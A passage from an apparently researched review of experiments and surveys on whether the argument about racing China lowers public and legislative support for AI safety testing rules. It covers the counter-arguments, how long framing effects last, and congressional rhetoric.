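People understood the arguments and partly believed them. The jobs argument made them expect more economic benefits, and the security argument made them expect more security benefits, but neither raised support for the subsidy. In the expectancy-value model, this can happen if people give those benefits little weight. With a weight of 0.2, the largest gain in the table would raise support by only 0.05 points. The confidence interval for each effect on support extends about 0.19 points either way, so the experiment would almost certainly have missed an effect that small.

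Park provides only weak evidence for the abstract's further claim that the arguments can backfire among people who care most about the environment. Among Democrats, support was lower in all five groups that read about the American-made requirement, but the drop was statistically significant only in the group that read both the jobs argument and how the parties had voted (−0.31). The effects also did not differ significantly by level of environmental concern.

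Another reason to be careful with the results on support is that, among Democrats, those more concerned about the environment supported the subsidy less, even in the control group. Park's measure of concern included support for subsidies on clean vehicles, so Democrats who liked such subsidies in general apparently liked this one less. They also expected it to do more for the environment. Park suggests that they may have wanted a stronger policy, but the pattern is odd enough to raise doubts about how well the question measured support.

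### When foreign competition changes opinion

A threat from a rival seems to persuade people more than a promise of jobs or growth at home. The clearest effects come from news that another country is building a weapon. In the climate experiments, the closest thing to a rival was an unnamed foreign supplier, and support hardly changed. Park cites a study by Carnegie and Gaikwad that fits this pattern: people became more opposed to trade with rival states after considering how it could affect national security.

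The military threat probably matters even on a fairly familiar subject. Familiarity is another possible explanation, since most Americans knew little about autonomous weapons in 2016 and had heard about climate change for decades. But if unfamiliarity were the main reason for the effect, the effect should have shrunk as people got used to AI. The shift in Gallup's 2025 poll was as large as in Brookings's 2018 poll, and DiGiuseppe and colleagues still found an effect in 2025.

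Opponents of AI safety rules can point to China as a rival and connect its progress to military power. Most voters have heard about the race with China, but far fewer have thought about any particular testing requirement, so their views on the requirement may be easier to change than their views on the race. The remaining difference is that opponents of a safety rule ask people to give up a protection, while advocates of weapons and electric vehicles ask them to support something the government would build or pay for. Neither the weapons experiments nor the climate experiments show that a rival's progress makes people willing to give up a protection.

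## Which counter-arguments hold up?

Most framing experiments give people an argument and no reply. In a real campaign, voters who hear that a safety rule will help China usually hear from the rule's supporters too. Experiments on other subjects suggest that a reply can cancel much of an argument's effect. Supporters of AI safety rules have six main replies. Nobody seems to have tested any of them against the China argument in a randomized experiment, but some have better evidence than others.

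### When people hear both sides

In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault argued that experiments presenting only one side of an issue make opinion look easier to move than it is. They randomly gave people one argument, the opposing argument or both. In one experiment, the arguments were that spending on the poor would give them a chance to get ahead and that it would raise taxes. In another, about a rally by an extremist group, the arguments were about free speech and public safety.

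People who heard only one argument tended to move toward it, even if it conflicted with their values, while those who heard both mostly took the position that fitted their existing values.

Americans chose safety over innovation about 65% of the time in Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, which is fairly good news for supporters of AI safety rules. But people also already want their country to be strong, and someone who cares most about that may hear both sides and still oppose a safety rule.

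In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman took the strength of each argument into account. They first had a separate group rate how persuasive various arguments were. Other participants then read different combinations of strong and weak arguments about a proposal to limit urban growth, sometimes seeing the same argument more than once. The strong arguments were that the proposal would preserve open space and that it would raise housing costs. The weak ones were that it would build stronger communities and that voters lacked the competence to decide such a complicated issue.

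Strong arguments changed opinions and weak ones mostly didn't, however often people saw them. Strong arguments on opposite sides roughly canceled each other out. A weak argument could backfire when people saw it next to a strong one on the other side. If the same is true of AI, supporters of a safety rule would do better to choose one strong reply than to use all six.

Aklin and Urpelainen (2013) found that weak replies can work too, at least for critics of a policy. In *Debating Clean Energy*, they surveyed about 1,000 Americans on new federal policies to promote solar and wind power. Some participants read a positive message, that renewable energy would create jobs or make the country energy independent. Some read a negative message, that it would raise energy prices or threaten domestic coal production, and others read one of each. Urpelainen explains in The Society Pages that the positive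 messages raised support among both liberals and conservatives, but any negative message, even one on a different subject, was enough to cancel the gain.

The sample was small for nine combinations of messages (one of two positive messages or none, with one of two negative messages or none). An equal split would have put about 111 people in each group. The difference in support between any two groups would have had a margin of error of up to 13 points, so a positive message could have kept part of its effect without anyone detecting it. In an experiment on fracking, opposing arguments also canceled each other out, but not in every combination.

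In the debate over AI rules, supporters can warn that AI could hurt people, and critics can warn that China could take the lead. Only the critics had a warning in the clean energy debate, so those results don't show which AI warning would persuade more people. They do suggest that supporters shouldn't rely on a purely positive reply, such as that good rules build trust.

### What a two-sided survey left out

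The best evidence on how an AI safety rule fares after a debate comes from the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the same survey of 1,202 adults that covered a treaty on autonomous weapons. Respondents also considered a rule requiring new AI programs to pass tests, run by the government or an independent body, before going into general use. Before giving a final answer, everyone read five arguments for the rule and five against, in alternating order, and rated each one.

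| Argument | Convincing | Very convincing |
|---|---|---|
| For: companies cut corners, so caution is worth some lost innovation | 84% | 40% |
| For: AI errors have already hurt people | 84% | 47% |
| For: government should prevent harm, as it does with new drugs | 83% | 39% |
| For: companies use AI to profit at their customers' expense | 82% | 45% |
| For: many AI programs are biased | 77% | 33% |
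| Against: federal bureaucrats would get too much power | 69% | 25% |
| Against: the private sector can handle testing faster | 64% | 22% |
| Against: existing laws already deal with harm | 62% | 20% |
| Against: caution would raise costs and hurt innovation | 60% | 20% |
| Against: the market will solve the problem | 59% | 19% |

In the end, 79% favored the tests and 20% opposed them. Many people found an objection convincing but still supported the rule. For the argument about bureaucrats, they were at least

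69 + 79 − 100 = 48%

of the sample. Republicans found the innovation argument more convincing than Democrats did (65% to 57%), yet they were at least as likely to favor the tests (84% to 81%).

The survey can't show how convincing people found the competitiveness argument, because none of the arguments about testing mentioned China or any other rival. The closest was the innovation argument, that Americans could lose out on many possible benefits of AI. The treaty questions did include an argument about enemies gaining an advantage, but the same passage included claims that AI weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer, so its 60% rating doesn't measure the point about rivals alone.

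The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says that experts from each side reviewed the arguments to make sure they were the strongest available. Leaving out the argument about US dominance in AI is therefore a serious omission, since the same page notes that the White House opposes regulation on those grounds. The survey probably just reused earlier questions, because its arguments about testing match those in the program's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) almost word for word.

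The rule was also only loosely related to the usual debate about China. It covered AI that makes important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or food stamps. Few people would expect testing a hiring program for bias to determine who wins the AI race with China. The 79% figure is therefore good evidence that people support that rule after a debate about bureaucracy and innovation, but weaker evidence that they support testing the most powerful models.

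Comparing the two surveys also shows that how convincing people find an argument is a poor measure of its effect. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who found the innovation argument convincing rose from 51% to 60%, but support for testing fell only slightly, from 80.5% to 79%. The 2024 survey covered 3,610 registered voters rather than all adults, which may explain some of the increase. The share who found the first argument against labeling deepfakes (fake images or recordings made with AI) convincing also rose, from 40% to 53%, so people in the second survey may have been more willing to call opposing arguments convincing.

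### The six replies

The table ranks the replies by the strength of the evidence that they would raise or protect support for safety rules. Some of this evidence comes from experiments covered in earlier sections.

| Reply | Closest evidence | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause accidents and other harm | An article about risks made people think AI regulation was more important | Yes, but not against the China argument |
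| The race itself is dangerous | Zhang and Dafoe's article about the risk of war may have slightly lowered support for military AI | Yes, but not on safety rules |
| Safety builds trust and adoption | Two imagined rules made people more comfortable with self-driving cars | Only the effect of rules, never the argument |
| Rules protect against theft and misuse by rivals | One poll found less support for national-security testing than for safety testing | Never |
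| The argument serves the companies that make it | Most people find other criticism of AI companies convincing | Never |
| China regulates AI too | None | Never |

Advocates of testing rely most on the reply that preventing accidents and harm matters more than any disadvantage a rule might bring the country. In Ho's experiment in Singapore, a message about danger outweighed good news about jobs, and the Program for Public Consultation's ratings suggest that actual cases persuade people more than general warnings. One argument described an AI program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, some of whom lost their homes. More people found this argument very convincing than any other, at 47%, compared with 39% for the general argument that government should prevent harm.

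Opponents of a safety rule can answer that Chinese AI is dangerous too, and that losing the lead would leave Americans exposed to it. This is a good objection because voters who worry about AI in general might then oppose the rule and want the United States to build AI first. Supporters can reply that a faulty American model would harm Americans even if China were behind, but nobody has measured how voters respond to this exchange.

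One counter-argument is that the race itself is dangerous, and both countries would be safer if neither cut corners. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues in detail in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that each country drops its safeguards for fear of the other, and both end up less secure.

A national rule, however, restrains only one side. Someone who accepts Abiri's description of the race could still think that the United States should keep going until China agrees to stop, so the reply is a better argument for a treaty than for an American testing requirement. In the 2024 survey, 77% wanted the United States to work toward a treaty regulating large-scale AI, and 85% were convinced by the argument that problems in one country could easily spread to all.

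If people trust AI more when someone has tested it, a safety rule could win customers for American companies. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes this point briefly in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026), where he writes that checking companies' claims is a critical step toward public confidence and adoption. Abiri adds that clear rules make investment less risky.

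The trust reply applies only to the competition for customers, but a country could have very popular chatbots and still fall behind in military power or the most advanced models.

Some evidence suggests that people accept a related claim, that regulation can strengthen American leadership. In the Program for Public Consultation's 2024 survey, 80% were convinced by the argument that a single federal AI agency would help the United States take a strong role in setting global standards. Only 51% were convinced by an opposing argument that such an agency would duplicate existing ones and stifle innovation. Among Republicans, the figures were 76% and 52%. Still, 84.5% were convinced by an argument that the agency would help prevent harm, so the appeal to leadership wasn't especially persuasive.

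The counter-argument about theft and misuse is that the lead matters and rules help protect it. A foreign intelligence service could quickly steal years of work from a company that guards its model poorly. Lawmakers of both parties made a similar argument at the Senate hearing in June 2026. Abiri is more concerned with misuse and argues that deregulation gives adversaries tools for information warfare.

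This reply supports a rule that requires better security, but not a test for bias. Some rules could make theft easier. When the Program for Public Consultation asked about making companies tell the government how they trained their AI, 59% found it convincing that disclosure raises the risk of a leak, but 74% still favored the requirement. The AI Policy Institute's poll on national-security testing doesn't show that talking about security is an effective reply, though it compared policies, not arguments.

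One counter-argument is that the competitiveness argument serves the companies that make it. This objection is meant to make people doubt the prediction because of who is making it. Abiri argues that companies like the claim because they want freedom from oversight, and politicians like it because it is simple. The super PAC Leading the Future, which has AI industry backers, is an obvious example.

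A company can benefit from a claim that is true. Many people who warn about China have no financial interest in AI, and an opponent can point out that safety advocates have their own interests. The high ratings for arguments about corporate greed suggest that voters would be receptive to the reply. But distrust of companies can also hurt proposals for regulation. In 2024, 61% found the argument that a single AI agency would be easier for corporations to lobby convincing.

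### Do safety rules cost the lead?

The counter-argument that China also regulates AI has the least evidence on whether it persuades people, but it is one of the easiest to check. In May 2026 President Trump canceled the signing of an order on AI testing a few hours before the ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. Sheehan objects that China largely caught up during the four years when it had the world's most burdensome AI rules.

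Under a Chinese regulation from 2023, companies must register their generative AI models with the government and test them before release. The tests include thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, and a model must give "correct" answers to at least 90% of them. China has continued to add rules. *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a draft regulation translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, requires companies and universities that create AI to arrange ethics reviews. China issued a trial version in April 2026.

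Sheehan's account also supports the other side. At first the tests slowed the release of Chinese models, and some companies waited several months for approval. Others moved from generative AI to industrial uses. Sheehan doesn't think regulation caused China to catch up, and gives more credit to researchers, money and computing power. American companies have more money and computing power, which Sheehan says helped them regain some of their advantage in the past year.

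China's experience shows that heavy regulation doesn't stop a country from catching up. It is weaker evidence that a leading country can regulate and stay ahead, because a lagging country can learn from the leader's methods. Voters may also dislike the comparison because China's tests were mainly for censorship. Supporters of an American rule would have to explain that they want to copy the testing but not its purpose.

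Abiri goes further and argues that deregulation makes a country less secure. By this argument, giving up safety rules to win the race makes sense only if a faster country gets a lasting lead, rules seriously slow innovation, and the extra speed improves security overall.

Abiri disputes the idea of a lasting lead, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The United States had few binding AI rules during that time, so light regulation isn't enough to protect a lead. But nobody knows whether stricter rules would have closed the gap sooner. A gap in test scores is also a poor measure of how many months one country is behind.

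Abiri's case that rules don't slow innovation rests partly on environmental policy, where standards for car makers helped to create Tesla and the Chinese company BYD. The comparison is only partly convincing. Emissions standards gave buyers and manufacturers a reason to switch to electric cars, while a testing requirement for AI doesn't create a market for a new product in the same way. Abiri also cites a research review which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. If AI rules are similar, they do little harm to competitiveness, which is a more modest and more believable claim than that they speed up innovation.

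Abiri considers security risks over three periods. In the near term, weaker rules leave the country open to cyberattacks and large-scale disinformation. Later, AI could help small groups make biological weapons. Eventually, companies racing each other could release systems that nobody can control.

These dangers are serious, but if AI capabilities spread between countries within months, an American rule can't keep them from people who would misuse them for long, because a foreign model will soon offer the same help. Some protections would still work. Abiri mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop a dangerous order whichever country's AI helped design it.

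The best reply to Abiri is that a small lead is easy to lose. If the United States is only six months ahead, the low end of David Sacks's estimate, even a modest delay noticeably shrinks that lead. The order Trump signed in June 2026 created a voluntary program for government testing 30 days before release. The canceled draft had allowed 90 days.

How much such a wait would cost if it were mandatory depends on whether companies can keep working during the tests. If they can, every model comes out one month later than it would have, and the lead shrinks once, from six months to five. The lead in the laboratory doesn't shrink at all, and the government could still use the model for defense before the public release. But if each test holds up work on the next model, the delays add up. After *n* models, the lead in months is

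6 − *n* × delay

A delay of one month per model would erase the lead after six models, and a delay of three months would erase it after two. This assumes that China has no delays of its own, but Sheehan's history suggests that it does.

Opponents are right that some safety rules could make a country lose its lead in AI, particularly rules that stop development while a regulator decides. The objection is much weaker against rules that require a short test alongside other work.

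## How large are framing effects, and how long do they last?

A single frame usually has a moderate effect on political attitudes just after people read it, and a small one if they also read the other side. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) reached this conclusion in *Real, but Limited* by combining the results of 138 political framing experiments. They also found moderate effects on emotions but negligible effects on behavior.

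Researchers usually call an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations small and one of about 0.5 medium. Suppose 70% of people support a testing rule and their opinions follow a bell curve. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations against the rule would reduce support to about 51%, while a shift of 0.2 would reduce it to about 63%. The smaller shift is the better guide to a public debate, because the experiments in which frames compete are more realistic and find small effects. The effect may be even smaller for AI rules, since Brodeur and colleagues' message about AI's benefits reduced support for regulation by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

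The finding on behavior matters because lawmakers notice phone calls and votes more than changes on a seven-point scale. Someone who likes a safety rule a little less after hearing about China, or more after hearing a reply, won't necessarily do anything about it.

Published averages may also be too high, because experiments that find no effect are harder to publish. *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments* (Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues, 2024) found that when researchers published non-significant results, they typically reported them alongside significant ones. The paper also re-analyzed 10 studies of how framing affects supporters of different parties, and many of the differences did not hold up. An experiment that seems to show the China argument working only on Republicans would therefore need to be repeated before anyone relied on it.

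### What is left after ten days

Most framing experiments measure opinion within minutes of the message. The few that surveyed people again later got very different results. The table shows four examples from earlier research, collected in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017).

| What the message was about | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Political strategy behind EU enlargement (effect on cynicism) | 0.44 points out of 5 | 0.02 after one week |
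| Special interests (effect on support for a bill) | 0.71 points out of 7 | 0.41 after 10 days |
| Economic benefits of Bulgaria and Romania joining the EU | 1.1 points out of 7 | 0.81 after two weeks |
| Regulation of hog farms, for or against | 24.1 percentage points | 25.2 after three weeks |

Some of these figures are uncertain. Only about half of the participants in the special-interests experiment answered the second survey, so the effect could have disappeared by then or not faded at all. The Bulgaria and Romania effect was 1.35 points after a week, higher than at the start, which probably reflects chance more than real growth. Still, it is hard to maintain Ho's suggestion, in the work on driverless vehicles, that framing effects never last.

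Coppock then ran 18 experiments of his own, 14 of them repeats of other researchers' work, and asked people the same questions again after about 10 days. He measured persistence as a ratio:

persistence = effect after 10 days / effect at first

On average, 44% of the initial effect remained after 10 days, so a message that lowered support for a rule by five points would still lower it by about two points at that time. Large effects didn't last any better than small ones. Before comparing the results, Coppock sorted the experiments by how long he expected their effects to last. He expected the effects of new information to last longest, and the effects of messages that only brought a familiar thought to mind to fade fastest.

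| Expected persistence | Average share left | One of the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 58% | Research on whether capital punishment deters crime (93%) |
| Moderate | 34% | Articles describing voters as polarized or moderate (22% and 28% in two samples) |
| Weak | 18% | What economists think about five policies (15%) |

The bottom row depends mostly on one experiment. Coppock gave more weight to precise results, and judging by the published standard errors, the experiment on economists' views supplies about 85% of the weight in that row. He expected its effect to fade because it more or less told people the "correct" answer, but he acknowledges it also gave them information. If that experiment moved to the top row, the averages would be about 46% for strong and 37% for weak, a gap small enough to be chance. New information probably does last longer, but the evidence is less clear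 than the table suggests.

Newspaper opinion pieces have some of the most durable effects. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested five op-eds in two experiments, one with the public and one with elites. The researchers randomly assigned 3,567 people, who had enrolled through an online tool, to a control group or one of five treatments (Morton 2018, *Weird Science*). The op-eds moved opinion on their subjects by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effects lasted at least a month.

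In Coppock's analysis of the op-eds, 52% of the initial effect remained after 10 days and 50% after 30, so nearly all of the decline came in the first 10 days. If the effect had kept halving every 10 days, only 12.5% would have remained after 30. He suggests that people give a new consideration extra weight at first and less later, but don't forget it. Op-eds make their case at length, though, and a slogan about China may have little lasting effect.

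### What makes an effect last

*Fleeting, fading, or far-reaching?*, a paper by Christian Baden and Sophie Lecheler, separates messages that make a thought easier to recall from messages that change what people believe. The China argument can do either. "We are in a race with China" reminds most Americans of something they already know, so any effect should fade as they think about other things. "This bill will hold back every new American model for three months" would be new to nearly everyone, and people may keep believing it long after they forget where they heard it.

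Factual replies have the same advantage. A voter who learns that the required test takes 30 days and companies can keep working in the meantime may remember this too. A slogan like "safety first" only reminds people of a value they already hold, and its effect is more likely to fade.

Knowledge of politics also affects how long people stay persuaded. Lecheler and de Vreese (2011), in *Getting real*, tracked framing effects among 625 people for up to two weeks. The effects lasted longest among people with moderate knowledge and faded much faster among those who knew a lot or very little. This is probably because well-informed people already have strong opinions to return to, while the least informed have little to connect a new argument with. Many Americans probably have moderate knowledge of AI rules, because they have heard of the technology and have some opinion of it but know little about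 any particular bill.

The evidence is mixed on whether repetition makes a frame's effect last. *What a difference a day makes?* (2013) reports that repeated frames don't systematically strengthen effects on opinion, although they can if the second exposure comes soon after the first. In another experiment, by Lecheler, Keer and colleagues, some people read a single article and others read one followed by three more with the same frame over the next two weeks. According to Communication Currents, a magazine about communication research, repetition strengthened the effect of the negative article but not of the positive one. The China argument is a warning, so it may gain more from repetition than a positive reply about trust and adoption would.

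Framing effects also last longer when people do not encounter competing frames. *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), a review of experiments that measured opinion over time, found that most effects outlasted the first exposure, but that how long they lasted depended heavily on whether people encountered competing frames. In *How Government-Controlled Media Shifts Policy Attitudes through Framing* (2022), Jennifer Pan, Zijie Shao and Yiqing Xu studied China, where competing frames are scarce. They showed participants state television news about issues on which the government had changed its position. The segments moved people toward the new position regardless of their existing views. The effect persisted for up to 48 hours, so it did not disappear when the survey ended, but the study does not show what happens over a campaign.

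### When the reply comes weeks later

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman compared the effects of opposing messages that people received together with those of messages received days or weeks apart. Messages received together neutralized each other. When the messages were separated, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the first had faded. But people who evaluated each message carefully as it arrived had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard earlier.

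The latest message doesn't always completely override earlier ones. *Framing politics* (Lecheler, 2010) describes an experiment in which 1,324 Dutch participants read an article about either the opportunities or the risks that Bulgaria and Romania brought to the EU market. Some later read the opposite article. The table shows their average opinion after each article, on a seven-point scale where higher is more favorable.

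| Time between articles | Opportunities, then risks | Risks, then opportunities | Final advantage of the latest article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4.10, then 3.86 | 2.71, then 3.33 | −0.53 |
| One day | 4.14, then 3.81 | 3.32, then 3.92 | +0.11 |
| One week | 4.45, then 3.97 | 3.39, then 4.03 | +0.06 |
| Two weeks | 4.46, then 3.51 | 3.38, then 3.94 | +0.43 |

Lecheler concludes that the latest frame had the strongest effect, and the second article did move every group in the expected direction. But by the end everyone in the table had read both articles, and when the articles were a day or a week apart, their order made almost no difference to final opinions. After the first article, the groups had been 0.8 to 1.4 points apart. The second article therefore mostly canceled the first one's effect rather than replacing it with its own.

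The final column rises from −0.53 to +0.43 as the gap gets longer, as expected if the first article's effect gradually faded. But each group had only 21 to 41 people, and the rise narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

If the latest message does have more influence, an advertisement about China would hurt a safety bill most just before a vote, and supporters could benefit from replying last. A reply two weeks late may also still work, which is encouraging for groups that can't afford to answer every advertisement the day it appears.

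The first message people see can matter more when they choose what to read. In Druckman, Fein and Leeper's *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (2012), some participants in an experiment on health care policy could choose what information to read. They tended to keep the opinion they formed after the first frame and reject later frames. Someone who first hears of an AI bill through a warning about China might likewise look for articles that confirm the warning and never read a good reply. Which message has the advantage may therefore depend on whether people care enough about the bill to look for more information.

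### Has everyone already heard the argument?

If an experiment finds that the China argument has no effect, opponents of safety rules can say that people had already heard it often enough to change their minds. Druckman and Thomas Leeper examined this problem, called pretreatment, in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (2012). In one study they controlled what people had heard beforehand, and in another the earlier exposure happened naturally. Both studies showed that such exposure can change an experiment's results.

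Pretreatment is a real possibility here, but it would usually shrink an effect without removing it. Suppose hearing the argument again restores whatever has faded and adds nothing more. Then

measured effect = full effect × (1 − share who have heard it × share of the effect they retain)

If the full effect is a five-point drop, and 80% of people have already heard the argument and retain half of its effect, the experiment would measure a drop of 5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 3 points. The measured effect would be close to zero only if nearly everyone had already heard the argument and retained nearly all of its effect. Constant repetition in the news could cause this, but it can't be assumed.

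The result closest to null comes from Zhang and Dafoe's June 2018 experiment, in which an article about staying ahead of China had little measurable effect. Most Americans had heard much less about an AI race then, so the result counts somewhat against the idea that familiarity explains weak effects. It isn't conclusive, though, because everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had already read an opening paragraph about an arms race.

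A better test would create the earlier exposure on purpose. Researchers could show a random half of the sample a fairly new version of the argument, such as a claim that a particular bill would delay American models by three months. Two weeks later, they could show it to a random half of each group and ask everyone about the bill. If the second showing lowered support only among people who hadn't read the argument before, and those who had were already less supportive, pretreatment would be a good explanation. If the argument had no effect on anyone at either point, it would be weak. Asking people whether they have heard the argument is cheaper but less reliable, because people who follow the news differ from others in many ways.

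If pretreatment explains a null result, then the large majorities for safety testing in recent polls already reflect the China argument's effect. Support might have been higher without that argument, but opponents of safety rules would not lower support much further by repeating it.

### From a survey to the news

Participants in a survey experiment have to look at the message, at least briefly. Jason Barabas and Jennifer Jerit examined how much this matters in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (2010) by comparing three national survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same subjects at about the same time. In the experiments, information increased people's knowledge and changed their attitudes. The real announcements had no discernible effect on the public as a whole. They had some effect on people who had come across the same facts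 in the media, but it was smaller than in the experiments and sometimes went in the opposite direction.

Part of the difference arises because only some people notice a given message. If a speech about China lowers support for a rule by five points among people who notice it, and 20% of the public notices, average support falls by one point, which is too small for an ordinary poll to detect. The effect was also smaller among people who did notice the announcements, possibly because they encountered other stories and opinions along with the facts.

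Most voters hear the China argument as a sentence in an advertisement or a news report, and they probably give it less attention than someone reading an article for a survey. A single exposure is therefore likely to have a smaller effect in a campaign than in an experiment.

None of the experiments in this section tracked the effect of a competitiveness frame about technology rules over time. The hog farm experiment measured support for regulation and the EU experiments tested economic frames, but none of them involved a rival country taking the lead. Researchers could add a second survey to the four-group experiment on AI testing outlined earlier, but it would be expensive because it would need many more people. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 people per group. If half of that effect remains after 10 days, detecting it takes four times as many, about 6,300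 per group. If one in five people doesn't come back for the second survey, each group has to start with nearly 7,900.

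## How do lawmakers use the argument, and does it move them?

Members of both parties in Congress say that the United States must beat China in AI, but there is little evidence that hearing this changes their positions on safety rules. In the one field experiment that comes close to testing this, which measured interest rather than votes, state legislators were about as interested in emails about technological competition as in emails about the ethics of AI.

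### What witnesses and senators said

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from these hearings using thematic analysis, which groups passages by the ideas they share. Leach looked for beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators took up, and found three: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are building technology that serves the country's values and interests. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism".

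People expressed AI nationalism in different ways. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker NVIDIA, wanted senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". Rijul Gupta, head of Deep Media, warned them not to adopt regulations like China's. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, said that China wanted its AI to reinforce Communist Party values, and wondered how to promote AI that strengthens democracy and open markets.

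Only Dally was talking about the lead. Gupta objected that strict rules resemble China's. That objection would apply even to a rule that delayed nothing, so pointing out that testing takes little time wouldn't answer it. Coons's concern is compatible with strict rules, because a government that wants AI to support democracy may have to require it.

The belief that AI is inevitable can work against safety rules even when nobody mentions China. Dally told senators that AI software could go anywhere in the world "at the press of a button". If that's true, American limits might only move development elsewhere. The subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, compared AI to a gold rush and said he didn't think a pause would happen.

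Leach shows that people used these arguments but doesn't count how often, so the study can't show whether senators talked more about the race than about safety. Leach was also looking for beliefs that suit the industry, so the method favored them. The industry's share of the witnesses is uncertain too. Leach puts it at ten of sixteen, but also writes that 21 people testified, and classes the professors Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio as partly industry. Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he was not a typical industry witness.

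By 2025 some senators were describing the race more bluntly. At a hearing that May, Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Abiri quotes both, along with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". But agreement about the race doesn't settle what the rules should be. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Biden called for AI safeguards and also insisted that America, not China, must lead its development.

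### From concerns to proposals

Strategy documents are a better guide to what a government plans to do than hearings, which show what politicians say in public. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analyzed 63 documents on AI that the federal government published between 2016 and 2020 and collected on its website. He read about 2,300 pages and coded more than 4,100 paragraphs for the problems, solutions and frames they contained. He coded them alone, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed.

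| Frame | Documents that mention it | Documents where it is the main frame |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

Ethics came up almost as often as innovation, but mostly in introductions and mission statements. Officials' specific proposals were usually for cooperation between government and industry, research and wider use of AI, access to data, or training for workers. These four made up 53% of the solutions Schiff counted. He suggests that officials acted more readily on ethical problems that have a technical fix, such as privacy, than on problems like inequality, where the remedies go beyond what American policymakers usually accept.

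The proposals that accompanied economic and geopolitical concerns therefore mainly aimed to build up American AI. They were closer to spending to stay ahead than to opposing safety rules.

Schiff's results are limited evidence about safety rules because he contrasted innovation with ethics and put safety in a "hybrid" category between the two, along with privacy and transparency. He did this because officials often discussed all three as ways to get more people to use AI. Risk assessments and reporting, the proposals closest to a safety requirement, were also hybrid. They ranked below the four most common proposals but above purely ethical ones.

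Some of these documents include the counterargument that safety helps a country compete. In a 2019 text, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, proposed making trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". Schiff worries that this makes ethics a means to economic ends. That is a fair concern about ethics in general, but supporters of a testing rule may not care much why an official backs it.

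Geopolitics was the main frame in only four documents, so federal officials at that time wrote much more about innovation in general than about a rival. But the documents end in 2020 and come mostly from the executive branch, so they are a poor guide to Congress today.

### Who started the race?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to China to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defense circles noticed immediately. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the consulting firm and defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described the AI contest as at least as important as the space race.

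The focus on China sharpened over the next few years. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI became a concern about China in particular. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a language model that rivaled the best American ones.

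Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concluded that the story of China racing the United States to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage arguing that many of the people promoting the race benefit from it through investments or looser rules, and that the real race to build human-level AI is mainly between American companies.

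Many people arguably have good reasons to believe in the AI race. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes China's 2017 plan, which called for the country to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition over AI. In October 2018, Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In *Winning the Defining Contest* (2025), Williams treats the race as real and writes that DeepSeek's model ended the story of American leadership in AI.

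Both sides can be right, because they are partly discussing different claims. The evidence that China wants to lead the world in AI is strong, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion doesn't contradict it. He disputes the much bolder claim that China is racing toward superintelligence in order to dominate other countries. The first claim is enough to argue that a testing rule will make American companies lose customers, but a lawmaker who says the rule will decide which country dominates the world needs the second, which has much less evidence behind it.

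The United States hasn't always acted as if it believed the bold claim either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that Washington has allowed NVIDIA to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The paper also warns that China may feel compelled to race if enough Americans insist that it already is.

### An experiment on more than 7,300 legislative offices

In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran a field experiment to find out what attracts lawmakers' attention to AI (*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Working with a nonpartisan think tank, they emailed every state legislator in the country an invitation to a webinar on AI that December. They randomly chose which of six emails each office received.

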